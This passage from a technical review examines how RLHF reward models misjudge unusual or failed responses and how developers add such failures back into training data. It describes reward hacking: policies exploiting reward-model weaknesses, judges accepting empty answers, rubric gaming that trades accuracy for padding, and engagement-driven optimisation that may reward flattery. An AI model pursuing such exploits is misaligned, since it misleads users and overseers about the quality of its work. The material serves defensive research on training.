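Training on the best rollouts alone did worst, barely improving on the 74.2% and 15.2% that the model solved before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Shen and colleagues conclude that the policy also needs bad responses for contrast. The low R² for the best rollouts is weaker evidence that their scores are wrong, because those scores are similar and R² tends to fall when scores vary less, even if the errors stay the same size.

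These results are compatible with *Chasing the Tail*, where rubrics were less accurate on good responses than on weak ones, because the two papers address different questions. A high score can reliably mean that a program works even when the reward model can't tell which of two working programs is better.

Group averages also hide individual mistakes. In one example from Zhang, Shen and colleagues, a program for converting fractions to decimals mixed two correct methods and put a bracket in the wrong place, a mistake the team says even GPT-4 could hardly spot. The reward model scored this program highly and gave a low score to a correct program that was harder to read. A policy trained on these scores would learn to write clear code, including code that fails. The ten repetitions on 164 problems covered about 16,400 solutions, so they had about a 1.6% chance of including a one-in-a-million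 failure.

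## How reward models score responses unlike their training data

Hu and colleagues left extreme pairs out of the Kuaishou dataset because they believed a reward model could already tell very good responses from very bad ones. Several teams have since tested trained reward models on text unlike anything annotators compare. The results depend on where the text comes from, and scores aren't always less reliable for text further from the training data.

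### Random tokens

The simplest test uses meaningless text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built sequences of 2,048 tokens, each chosen uniformly at random. They scored eight sequences for each of 100 prompts with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a 2025 model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. On average, the random sequences scored −3.42 and GPT-5's answers to the same prompts scored +17.48. None of the 800 sequences scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to its prompt.

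The premise holds by a wide margin here. In the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a 20.9-point lead would lose about one comparison in a billion. It is very unlikely that anyone labelled random tokens for this reward model, so the low scores must come from pretraining and from labels on other text.

However, the test covers only one kind of bad text. The best and worst of the eight sequences for a prompt differed by only 1.8 points on average, probably because long random sequences are all similar mixes of word fragments, languages and code. Uniform sampling would almost never produce a loop, a cut-off explanation or a sensible answer with one wrong number.

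### A preference for predictable text

The scores may be low because reward models favour text that a language model can easily predict. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, an early open model, to choose the better response on one kind of task, such as Python problems, and tested it on another, such as American history. They repeated this for 69 combinations of tasks and compared the reward model's choices with those of a rule that uses no labels and picks the response with the lower perplexity. Perplexity is low when the original language model gives a text's tokens high probabilities. The reward model made the same choice as this rule on 70% of test examples and chose the better response on 66%.

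The cause is unclear. The reward model's last layer started from random values, so it had no built-in preference for predictable text. The strength of the model's preference for predictable responses had a correlation of only 0.2 with how often those responses were better in the training pairs, so the model may not have learned the preference from those pairs. Clymer and colleagues think that fine-tuning may pick up features more easily when they are common in pretraining text, though they call their evidence for this weak.

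A reward model that marks random tokens down for being improbable could still give a good score to text that repeats in a loop, which is an obvious failure but extremely predictable. None of the 69 combinations tested this.

Some of the failures would be obvious to any annotator. When a prompt offered $100 for disobeying its instructions, the reward model scored blatantly disobedient answers higher. It also scored accurate answers higher when the prompt explicitly asked for inaccurate ones. These models are old, and larger ones did no better on average on the test sets built to expose such errors, although the largest had only 30 billion parameters.

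### Small changes to ordinary answers

Researchers can also alter an ordinary answer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics problems in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. Their reward models were trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, so the results apply only loosely to models trained on preference pairs. In one test, the team changed the reward model's input and then used its scores to choose among several solutions. The table shows the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks, for a small general model and a larger mathematics model.

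| What the reward model saw | Llama 1B, best of 8 | Qwen 7B, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 66.5% |
| Full solution without the question | 32.2% | 66.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% | 65.5% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% | 64.6% |
| Full solution with the wrong question | 24.0% | 65.4% |

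For the Llama model, the reward model added 10.4 points, and 7.4 of them remained after Xu and colleagues deleted the question. They conclude that reward models score solutions mostly on coherence and much less on whether they answer the question. However, a solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, so a reward model may be able to reconstruct much of the question. Giving it the wrong question eliminated the whole gain. The differences for the Qwen model are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

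Cut-off answers are more relevant here because filtering removes them. In a separate test, the team compared each solution's score before and after removing some of its steps. Scores changed most when only the final answer remained. But the analysis recorded the size of each change and not its direction, so it doesn't show whether cut-off solutions scored lower than complete ones.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading general reward models on pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. They altered the pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as adding typos, paraphrasing the text, putting ten quotation marks on either side of it, or translating it into Spanish and back. The models consistently lost accuracy. Under some of the more adversarial changes, accuracy fell below chance, meaning a model preferred the worse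 response more often than the better one.

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct response always puts its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. Some of the reward model's original accuracy had come from using the format as a sign of correctness, not from mathematical ability.

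Most of the changes affected both responses in a pair equally, so both scores could move without changing their order. Some barely reduced accuracy but changed the scores drastically. That could matter in policy training, where one rollout may contain a formatting quirk that another lacks. If the quirk raises the score more than a correct answer does, training will reinforce the quirk.

Typos and headings caused more errors than random tokens, even though they are much less unusual. A likely explanation is that almost every feature of a random sequence lowers its score, whereas an altered answer has both good and bad features for the reward model to weigh. If so, reward models will have more trouble with unlabelled failures that still look like good answers in some respects, such as a detailed, well-organised reply that gives a dangerous dose.

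### Every possible one-word answer

Researchers can test every possible answer when answers are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" comes from this experiment. The Llama-based models had about 128,000 tokens each and the Gemma-based models about 256,000.

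Much of a vocabulary makes no sense as an answer, since it includes word fragments, pieces of code and strings of spaces. The reward models gave most tokens low scores and a small number far higher ones, so on average nonsense again scored low.

The lowest-scoring tokens differed between models. In one Gemma-based model they were mainly slurs and words for violence, while in a Llama-based model from the same developer most were programming fragments, such as ".assertFalse". Both models also ranked some words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear mostly in rejected training responses, with too few neutral or positive uses to balance them. If so, the choice of training pairs taught the models to penalise the words themselves and not only abusive uses of them.

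The researchers compared the models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. They ranked more than 7,000 of its items by each model's scores and measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which depends on how often two rankings put a pair in the same order. The correlation between two reward models averaged 0.55, which means they agreed on about 78% of pairs. The correlation between a reward model and the website's visitors averaged 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs.

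The models' rankings matched people's less closely at the bottom of the ranking. The correlation was 0.19 among the 100 items visitors ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest, where models and visitors ordered only about 54% of pairs the same way. Visitors put the Holocaust last, but most models ranked it substantially higher. The comparison is rough, because the website's visitors were not a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question.

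The models' scores also separated good answers more than bad ones. Christian and colleagues took a list of words that experts had rated from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive) and measured how much the score changed with each step in rating. In eight of the ten models, the score changed more with a step between two positive words than with a step between two negative words. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed this clearly.

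Coarse scores for bad responses need not harm a policy, since the order of bad responses hardly matters as long as they all score low. Christian and colleagues are more concerned, because annotators are asked to choose the better response and never the worse one, which may make reward models less sensitive to harm. Choosing the better response in a pair also identifies the worse one, so the wording of the question could matter only by changing what annotators pay attention to. Psychologists have found such effects in people, but this study did not test for them in annotators.

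Common words scored higher than rare ones, and all ten models showed this bias for the prompt about the best thing ever. Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers adjusted for sentiment. The bias then remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". This is consistent with the preference for predictable text that Clymer and colleagues found. This bias may help reward models reject nonsense, but it would also lower the score of a correct but unusual word such as "equinoxes".

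Evasive answers could also score highly. "Depends" was among the high-scoring answers to questions about both the best and the worst thing ever. A policy trained on many such questions might learn to avoid answering them.

Scoring every possible response soon becomes impractical as responses get longer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion two-token responses, which would take six months to score at 1,000 per second. Three-token responses would take about 66,000 years, so researchers testing longer responses have to sample them or search for particular ones.

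### What an average can hide

Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model gave low scores to random tokens but scored gibberish produced by optimisation higher than GPT-5's answers.

The two results are compatible. With no successes in 800 attempts, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.4% of random sequences would beat GPT-5's answer. But the number of possible sequences of that length has more than 10,000 digits, so even a tiny share of them is an enormous number. If one random sequence in a billion scored 30 points above the rest, the average would rise by 0.00000003 points, and a sample of 800 would almost certainly miss every such sequence.

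A reward model's scores can therefore be right for nearly all unusual text and badly wrong for a small part of it. Random sampling mostly tests typical text, but training a policy favours whichever responses score highest, including any that the reward model scores too high by mistake. Clymer and colleagues warn that a reward model used to train a policy has to generalise well even in the worst case, because the policy may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

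The KL penalty strongly protects against very improbable text such as gibberish. Suppose the reference policy gives each token of a 200-token string of gibberish a probability of one in 100,000, so the whole string has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. At β = 0.5, the string would need a lead of about 1,150 points to offset that in the exact solution. The penalty protects much less against a wrong dose that the model already gives once in a thousand answers, where a lead of 3.5 points would be enough. With a weak penalty, a policy can also reach very improbable text in small steps, as the early summarisation models did.

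### Why benchmarks miss these errors

The reward model in these tests averaged 84.1 out of 100 on RewardBench 2 and scored 98.4 on its test for spotting off-topic answers. The benchmark did little to reveal the problem because of the responses it contains.

The responses in *RewardBench 2* come from 20 language models or from people. Each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, except in a small section on ties. *RewardBench 2* obtained some of the wrong responses by telling models to make subtle factual errors, or by giving them a slightly different prompt so that the answer missed the point. It kept a factual answer only if two judge models agreed on its accuracy, and every mathematics problem was checked by hand. Of about 3,000 prompts, 1,865 remained. These steps make the benchmark a demanding test of fine judgement, but they also filter the test data in much the same way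 as the training data.

The benchmark also has only about 7,500 responses, so it is unlikely to include a one-in-a-million failure. If one did appear and scored above every other response, overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points, but policy training on the same reward model could lead the policy to produce that kind of failure most of the time.

Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model chooses among ordinary responses. *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and results in best-of-16 sampling across 113 reward models. The 16 responses all came from a policy without preference training, so they resembled the responses in the benchmark.

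The benchmark was a weaker predictor of reinforcement learning results. The developers trained policies with 17 reward models and found that those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed similarly well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse, mainly, the developers believe, because their base model differed from the policy's. The developers reported the best checkpoint from each training setup, so their results would not show a policy that improved at first and then collapsed.

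Other teams have seen such collapses. *R-Align* (2026) describes policies trained with two reward models that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other became much worse across general questions, science, code and instruction following. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to get higher scores by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. A reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a better policy.

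The ranking of two reward models can also change during policy training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies language models used as reward models, or judges, compares a policy that learned from a specially trained judge with one that learned from an off-the-shelf judge. The first policy's quality rating peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the second policy's 542. Each judge's accuracy on a fixed set of test pairs is a single figure, which cannot show when its policy will start to decline.

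### The missing comparison

None of these studies varied the pre-filter. Most tested finished reward models, and Christian and colleagues note that poor documentation of training data makes it hard to trace a model's behaviour to particular choices. The results therefore show where reward models go wrong but don't prove that filtering was the cause.

Filtering is unlikely to explain how reward models score the strangest text. Random tokens and optimised gibberish would almost never appear in an unscreened candidate pool, so removing the screen would not have given the reward model any labels on them. Filtering matters more for failures that models produce and screens remove, such as loops, cut-off answers and insults. Hu and colleagues would need evidence from these cases to support their premise, but the tests hardly cover them.

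Two experiments varied the training data in other ways. In their later study of pretraining biases, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 preference pairs. More pairs narrowed the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based models in how they ranked one-word answers, but it took roughly 100,000 to narrow it substantially. Models based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Training on labels for ordinary responses can therefore correct scores for quite different ones, but it takes many pairs and works better for some base models than others. The team varied the source and number of pairs but did not test a quality screen.

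Clymer and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of poor responses and tested them on pairs of better ones. In the programming version, each training pair contained a program with one bug and another with at least four. Reward models often coped well with this broad group of changes, but the version based on general instructions was hard enough that the team included it in its benchmark of 15 difficult cases. A screen creates the reverse situation, in which a reward model learns from good responses and may later have to score poor ones. Running the experiment in that direction, with loops and cut-off answers among the test responses, would test the premise directly.

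## Putting failures back into the training data

Several teams have taken a finished set of labelled examples, added bad responses of a kind it lacked, retrained the reward model and measured what changed. Most of the added responses needed no annotator, because the way the team obtained each one already showed that it was the worse response.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

The easiest way to get bad responses is to reuse responses to other prompts in the dataset, since an excellent explanation of the tides is a bad answer to a question about leap years. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, shuffled a preference dataset so that each prompt had its own two responses and four borrowed from two other prompts. They labelled each of the prompt's own responses as better than each borrowed one, which gives eight new pairs, and any two borrowed responses as a tie, which gives six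 more.

The new pairs were meant to stop the reward model from relying on features unrelated to the prompt, such as length or bold type. If the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always picking the longer response. In the new pairs, the response written for the prompt is the chosen one, whether it is long or short. For a reward model built on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained with DPO using the new reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5% using the old one.

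These pairs cover only one kind of failure, fluent text on the wrong subject, which strong reward models already detect well. Most of the gain probably came from weakening the link between length or format and the label. The labelling rule also assumes that even the rejected response to a prompt is acceptable. If the insulting reply about leap years had passed screening and become a rejected response, the rule would label it as better than a polite explanation of the tides. The method therefore suits screened data, and a developer who adds real failures should leave them out of the shuffle.

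### Cutting answers short

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) restored something close to the incomplete answers that screens remove. The judge models they studied received a question, a reference answer and a response, and replied yes or no on whether the response was correct. In one reinforcement learning run, the policy had collapsed into answers of fewer than 30 tokens that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them. Other judges, including leading commercial models, made the same mistake to varying degrees.

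To correct this, the team drew 20,000 questions from a training set of 160,000 examples and had GPT-4o mini answer them. They kept only the first sentence of each answer, labelled it incorrect, and added these examples to the training data. They then tested the retrained judges on ten uninformative responses absent from that data. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the original data accepted three of these about 11% of the time on one general-reasoning benchmark. With the additions, the rate for the same three fell below 3%. A 32-billion-parameter version still accepted some uninformative responses about 5% of the time on that benchmark, but at most 0.2% of the time on another covering many subjects.

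With the extra negative examples, the smaller judge agreed with GPT-4o about ordinary answers as closely as the one trained on the original data, which suggests the additions did not make it too strict. They required 20,000 short generations and no annotation. They also helped with responses that looked quite different, including bare punctuation, so labels on one kind of empty answer can help the judge with other kinds. The rule will sometimes be wrong, because the first sentence of an answer to an easy question may contain the whole solution.

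### Searching for overrated responses

Borrowed and shortened answers represent failures that somebody has already thought of, but a search can find others. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy to look for responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. The second model is used to identify bad responses that the first rates highly, much as a program identified highly rated but wrong solutions for OpenAI's mathematics dataset.

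The search found different weaknesses in each of three leading public reward models. One rewarded long answers with nonsense in the middle, which a gibberish filter would probably have removed. When people compared the discovered responses with ordinary ones, they disagreed with the reward model and preferred the ordinary response in 79% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model. For the model with the lowest figure, automatically labeling the discovered response as worse would have disagreed with people, or broken a tie, in about a fifth of pairs.

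The team then trained its own 8-billion-parameter reward models. It added about 1,000 pairs to an existing preference dataset and retrained the reward model from scratch. In each pair, the chosen response was an above-average ordinary response and the rejected one was a discovered failure. After a second round, the search for failures no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one, and training was more stable than with borrowed responses.

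Adding failures back to the training data raised RewardBench accuracy only from 83.3% to 84.0%. In a simulation that treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores, the best policy also improved only slightly. The main benefit was that training could run longer before it went wrong.

The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training. Each round took about 192 GPU-hours for the search and 32 for retraining the reward model. Failures found for one reward model seldom transferred to another, so a developer could not easily reuse them across projects. Adding more than about 1,000 of the discovered responses made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest this may be because the responses were too alike.

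The search relies on disagreement between the two reward models, so it misses any failure that both overrate. This gap is serious when both models learned from the same screened pairs. Disagreement is also a poor guide to quality among ordinary responses, where its correlation with the true score was only −0.05, compared with −0.70 among the discovered ones. Penalizing disagreement during policy training would therefore mostly add noise until the policy began producing unusual text.

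Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used the reward model to steer the search as each response was written. They looked for bad responses with high scores and good responses with low ones. They started from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which they expected to influence the reward model most. The model already ranks these pairs with confidence, which makes them much like the ones Hu and colleagues discarded at Kuaishou.

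Adding one variant of each response in those pairs enlarged a dataset by 10%, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. Borrowing responses from other prompts had expanded the same dataset to 340,296 pairs. The retrained reward model was more robust on average when the researchers padded responses or repeated and misspelt harmful words, though slightly less so when they capitalised those words. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each figure comes from 512 test pairs, so chance could explain drops of this size.

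Simpler methods, such as random changes to the text, were about as successful as the guided search at finding bad responses with high scores, which are the ones that matter for unlabelled failures. The guided search had its clearest advantage in finding good responses that the reward model underrated. Pathmanathan and Huang also warn that no such search can produce every possible failure.

### Which failures need no annotator

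A developer can label a response automatically if a simple procedure guarantees that it is worse than the response it is paired with. A program can repeat one line of a good explanation fifty times, delete the second half or replace the text with random tokens. It can also detect many loops that the model produced itself. These responses are worse for almost any prompt, so nobody has to read them. Like screening, automatic labeling saves annotators work, but it also lets the reward model train on these failures.

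Automatic labels work less well for subtle failures. Suppose a program changes "5 milligrams" to "50 milligrams" in a medical answer. The new answer is worse only if the old dose was right and the new one is wrong, and for some drugs both doses are normal. A program can't check a dose the way it checks arithmetic, so someone who knows the pharmacology has to judge whether the label is right.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) partly addresses this problem by building training examples in which specific, named quality attributes of a response are changed. This is more precise than swapping whole responses, but the developer still has to choose the attributes, and whoever makes the changes has to make them correctly.

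Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, treated the two kinds of failure separately when they trained a model at Huawei to answer questions about images. A rule gave zero reward to any rollout with a repetition loop or mixed languages, so the reward model needed no labels for either. For subtler failures, a language model rewrote ordinary responses and marked which criteria each new version met. Two other models checked the marks, and a program removed versions that had accidentally kept the right answer.

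The team used the 1,000 constructed responses to test its reward model, not to train it. The table shows how often, in percent, the model gave undeserved credit. Normally, the model only extracts the answer from a response, and a program compares it with the correct one. In the second row, the model itself judges the answer.

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Off topic | Wrong but plausible | Written to deceive |
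|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks the answer | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Model judges the answer | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Off-topic responses, which developers can get without extra work by shuffling prompts, caused the fewest errors. The method that made more errors on every kind of abnormal response was slightly more accurate on ordinary ones, so a developer with only ordinary test data would have picked the worse method.

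A reward model can also learn the wrong feature from constructed failures. If every incomplete answer in the training data breaks off in mid-sentence, the model may learn to reward a final full stop rather than completeness. If every looping answer is paired with an excellent one, the labels cannot separate the effect of looping from that of other differences in quality, as in the two-feature example. Developers can reduce both risks by constructing each type of failure in several ways and pairing it with weak answers as well as strong ones.

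### New labels for each new policy

Developers can also wait until the policy produces a failure and then label it. To do this, they sample from the current policy, collect comparisons, update the reward model, train the policy further and repeat. Anthropic did this for an assistant in 2022, and Meta did it for Llama 2 in 2023. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, production training is rarely a single pass.

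Repeated rounds work well for failures that start out rare but score highly. In the exact solution described earlier, a one-in-a-million failure can grow to 2.2% of a policy's outputs if the reward model overrates it enough. The first 400,000 candidates would probably not include it, but 1,000 fresh responses from the trained policy would contain about 22 examples of it. However, one version of the policy has to learn the failure first, so the new labels must arrive before anyone releases that version.

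*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 such versions of a Meta model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chats. For each version, annotators compared responses in recent conversations or talked to the characters themselves. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, the two most frequent failures, and the team changed the other questions on the form as new problems appeared. When testing whether a character followed its instructions, annotators wrote a better reply if both candidates failed. This produced a usable pair even though a comparison cannot record that both responses are bad.

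Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, meaning how many people used the characters (breadth) and how much they used them (depth). The exception was version 12. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. Among real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

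Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised the policy, and decided to keep the reward model's win rate below 65% afterwards. The next three versions did better. Fresh labels therefore did not remove the need to limit each step. The two sets of prompts revealed the problem before the user test did, and this is a useful check for any developer with more than one source of prompts. But engagement is an imperfect measure of quality, because people may keep talking to a character that flatters or misleads them.

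The team also pre-filtered the data in these rounds, removing conversations that failed safety or privacy checks and pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emoji. Collecting new samples does not help with a failure if the same filter removes it every time.

A cheaper variant reuses old labels. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) paused training and refitted the reward model on the 2,000 existing pairs most similar to the policy's current outputs. After two rounds with a small GPT-2 model, the policies from two of their four selection rules each won 55% of comparisons against a policy trained with 75,000 pairs. This method can make better use of relevant labels, but it cannot supply a label for a failure that no annotator has seen.

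### Writing the failure down

A developer can use a written criterion to penalise a failure without having an example of it. For instance, a rubric for medical questions might say that the answer must not give a dose above the safe maximum. A judge model can apply this rule to the first response that breaks it, even if such failures occur once in a million responses and never appeared in a candidate pool.

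In practice, rubrics contain few criteria of this kind. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 criteria for 500 medical and scientific prompts. Criteria that rewarded the response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the total weight, while those that depended on the response being correct or leaving something out carried only 8.6%. On average, an answer could fail every criterion in the second group and lose less than a tenth of its reward. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

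Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such rubrics and had three leading models compare its medical answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. This happened even though a strong judge had applied the rubrics accurately during training.

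The imbalance in the rubrics is a plausible cause. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. But the team did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics and ran each setting only once, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

This is difficult partly because people can list what a good answer should contain far more easily than every way it could go wrong. The overdose criterion, for example, helps only if someone thinks to include it. The weight given to a criterion is easier to correct. Yu and colleagues marked some criteria as essential and set the reward to zero if a response failed one, so extra detail could not make up for a critical mistake. A developer could do the same for a few dangerous failures.

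### A small unscreened share

A developer can keep most of the savings from screening and still learn what it removes, for example by letting a random 2% of candidates bypass the screen, labeling them, and recording everything the screen removes from the rest. This combines parts of the methods above, but none of these studies tested the whole combination.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a typical collection contains 200,000 to 800,000 candidate responses. With 400,000 candidates, the unscreened share contains 8,000 responses. The table shows how many failures the developer should expect to find at different failure rates, if each response fails independently.

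| Failure rate | Expected in all 400,000 | Expected in the 2% share | Chance that the share contains at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 400 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 0.4 | 0.008 | 0.8% |

The share therefore helps find failures that occur about once in a thousand responses but is nearly useless for one-in-a-million failures. If annotators don't find a particular failure among the 8,000 responses, the developer can be 95% confident that it occurs less than about once in 2,700 responses. This gives the developer some reassurance about loops but very little about overdoses. To address rarer failures, the developer needs prompts that make them more likely, a deliberate search or a written criterion.

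According to the same guide, human comparisons cost $2 to $5 each, and a model judge costs about a tenth of that. Labelling all 8,000 responses by hand would cost $16,000 to $40,000. Rules can label the obvious loops and fragments, and a model can label abuse. People should check a small sample of both, because a rule against repetition may also remove a song with a chorus. The reward model should not be the judge, because pairs it picks itself cannot reveal its mistakes.

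For this share, annotators could mark single responses as pass or fail instead of comparing two. In *SoliReward*, five annotators agreed on 77% of such labels for videos, compared with 55% for comparisons, and agreement was still higher after correcting for chance. Each failed response can then form a pair with every passing response to the same prompt. *SoliReward* does not treat two failed videos as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other, and the same caution applies to text.

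The record makes better sampling possible. Suppose the screen removes 20,000 of the 400,000 candidates, including all 400 loops. If the developer draws 4,000 responses from the removed group and 4,000 from the rest, the expected number of loops is 80, compared with 8 in a random sample of the same size from all candidates. Each response from the removed group then represents 5 candidates and each of the others represents 95, so weighting the responses by those numbers recovers the original proportions. No weights could do that if the sample included nothing from the removed group. However, failures that the screen cannot detect become rarer in the sample. A wrong dose that occurs once in a thousand responses and always passes the screen would appear about 4 times instead of 8.

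For each removed response, the record should contain the prompt, the text, the decoding settings and the rule or score that removed it. Without collecting new labels, the developer can then score all 20,000 with the finished reward model and look for any that score above the accepted responses to the same prompt. These are either failures that the reward model scores too highly or good answers that the screen removed by mistake, and a person can read them to tell which. The developer could then add half of the confirmed failures to the training data and test on the other half, which would show whether the correction carries over to failures left out of training.

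If the decoding settings make a response impossible, it can't appear in either the share or the record. The developer should therefore sample the unscreened candidates with the settings that later rollouts will use.
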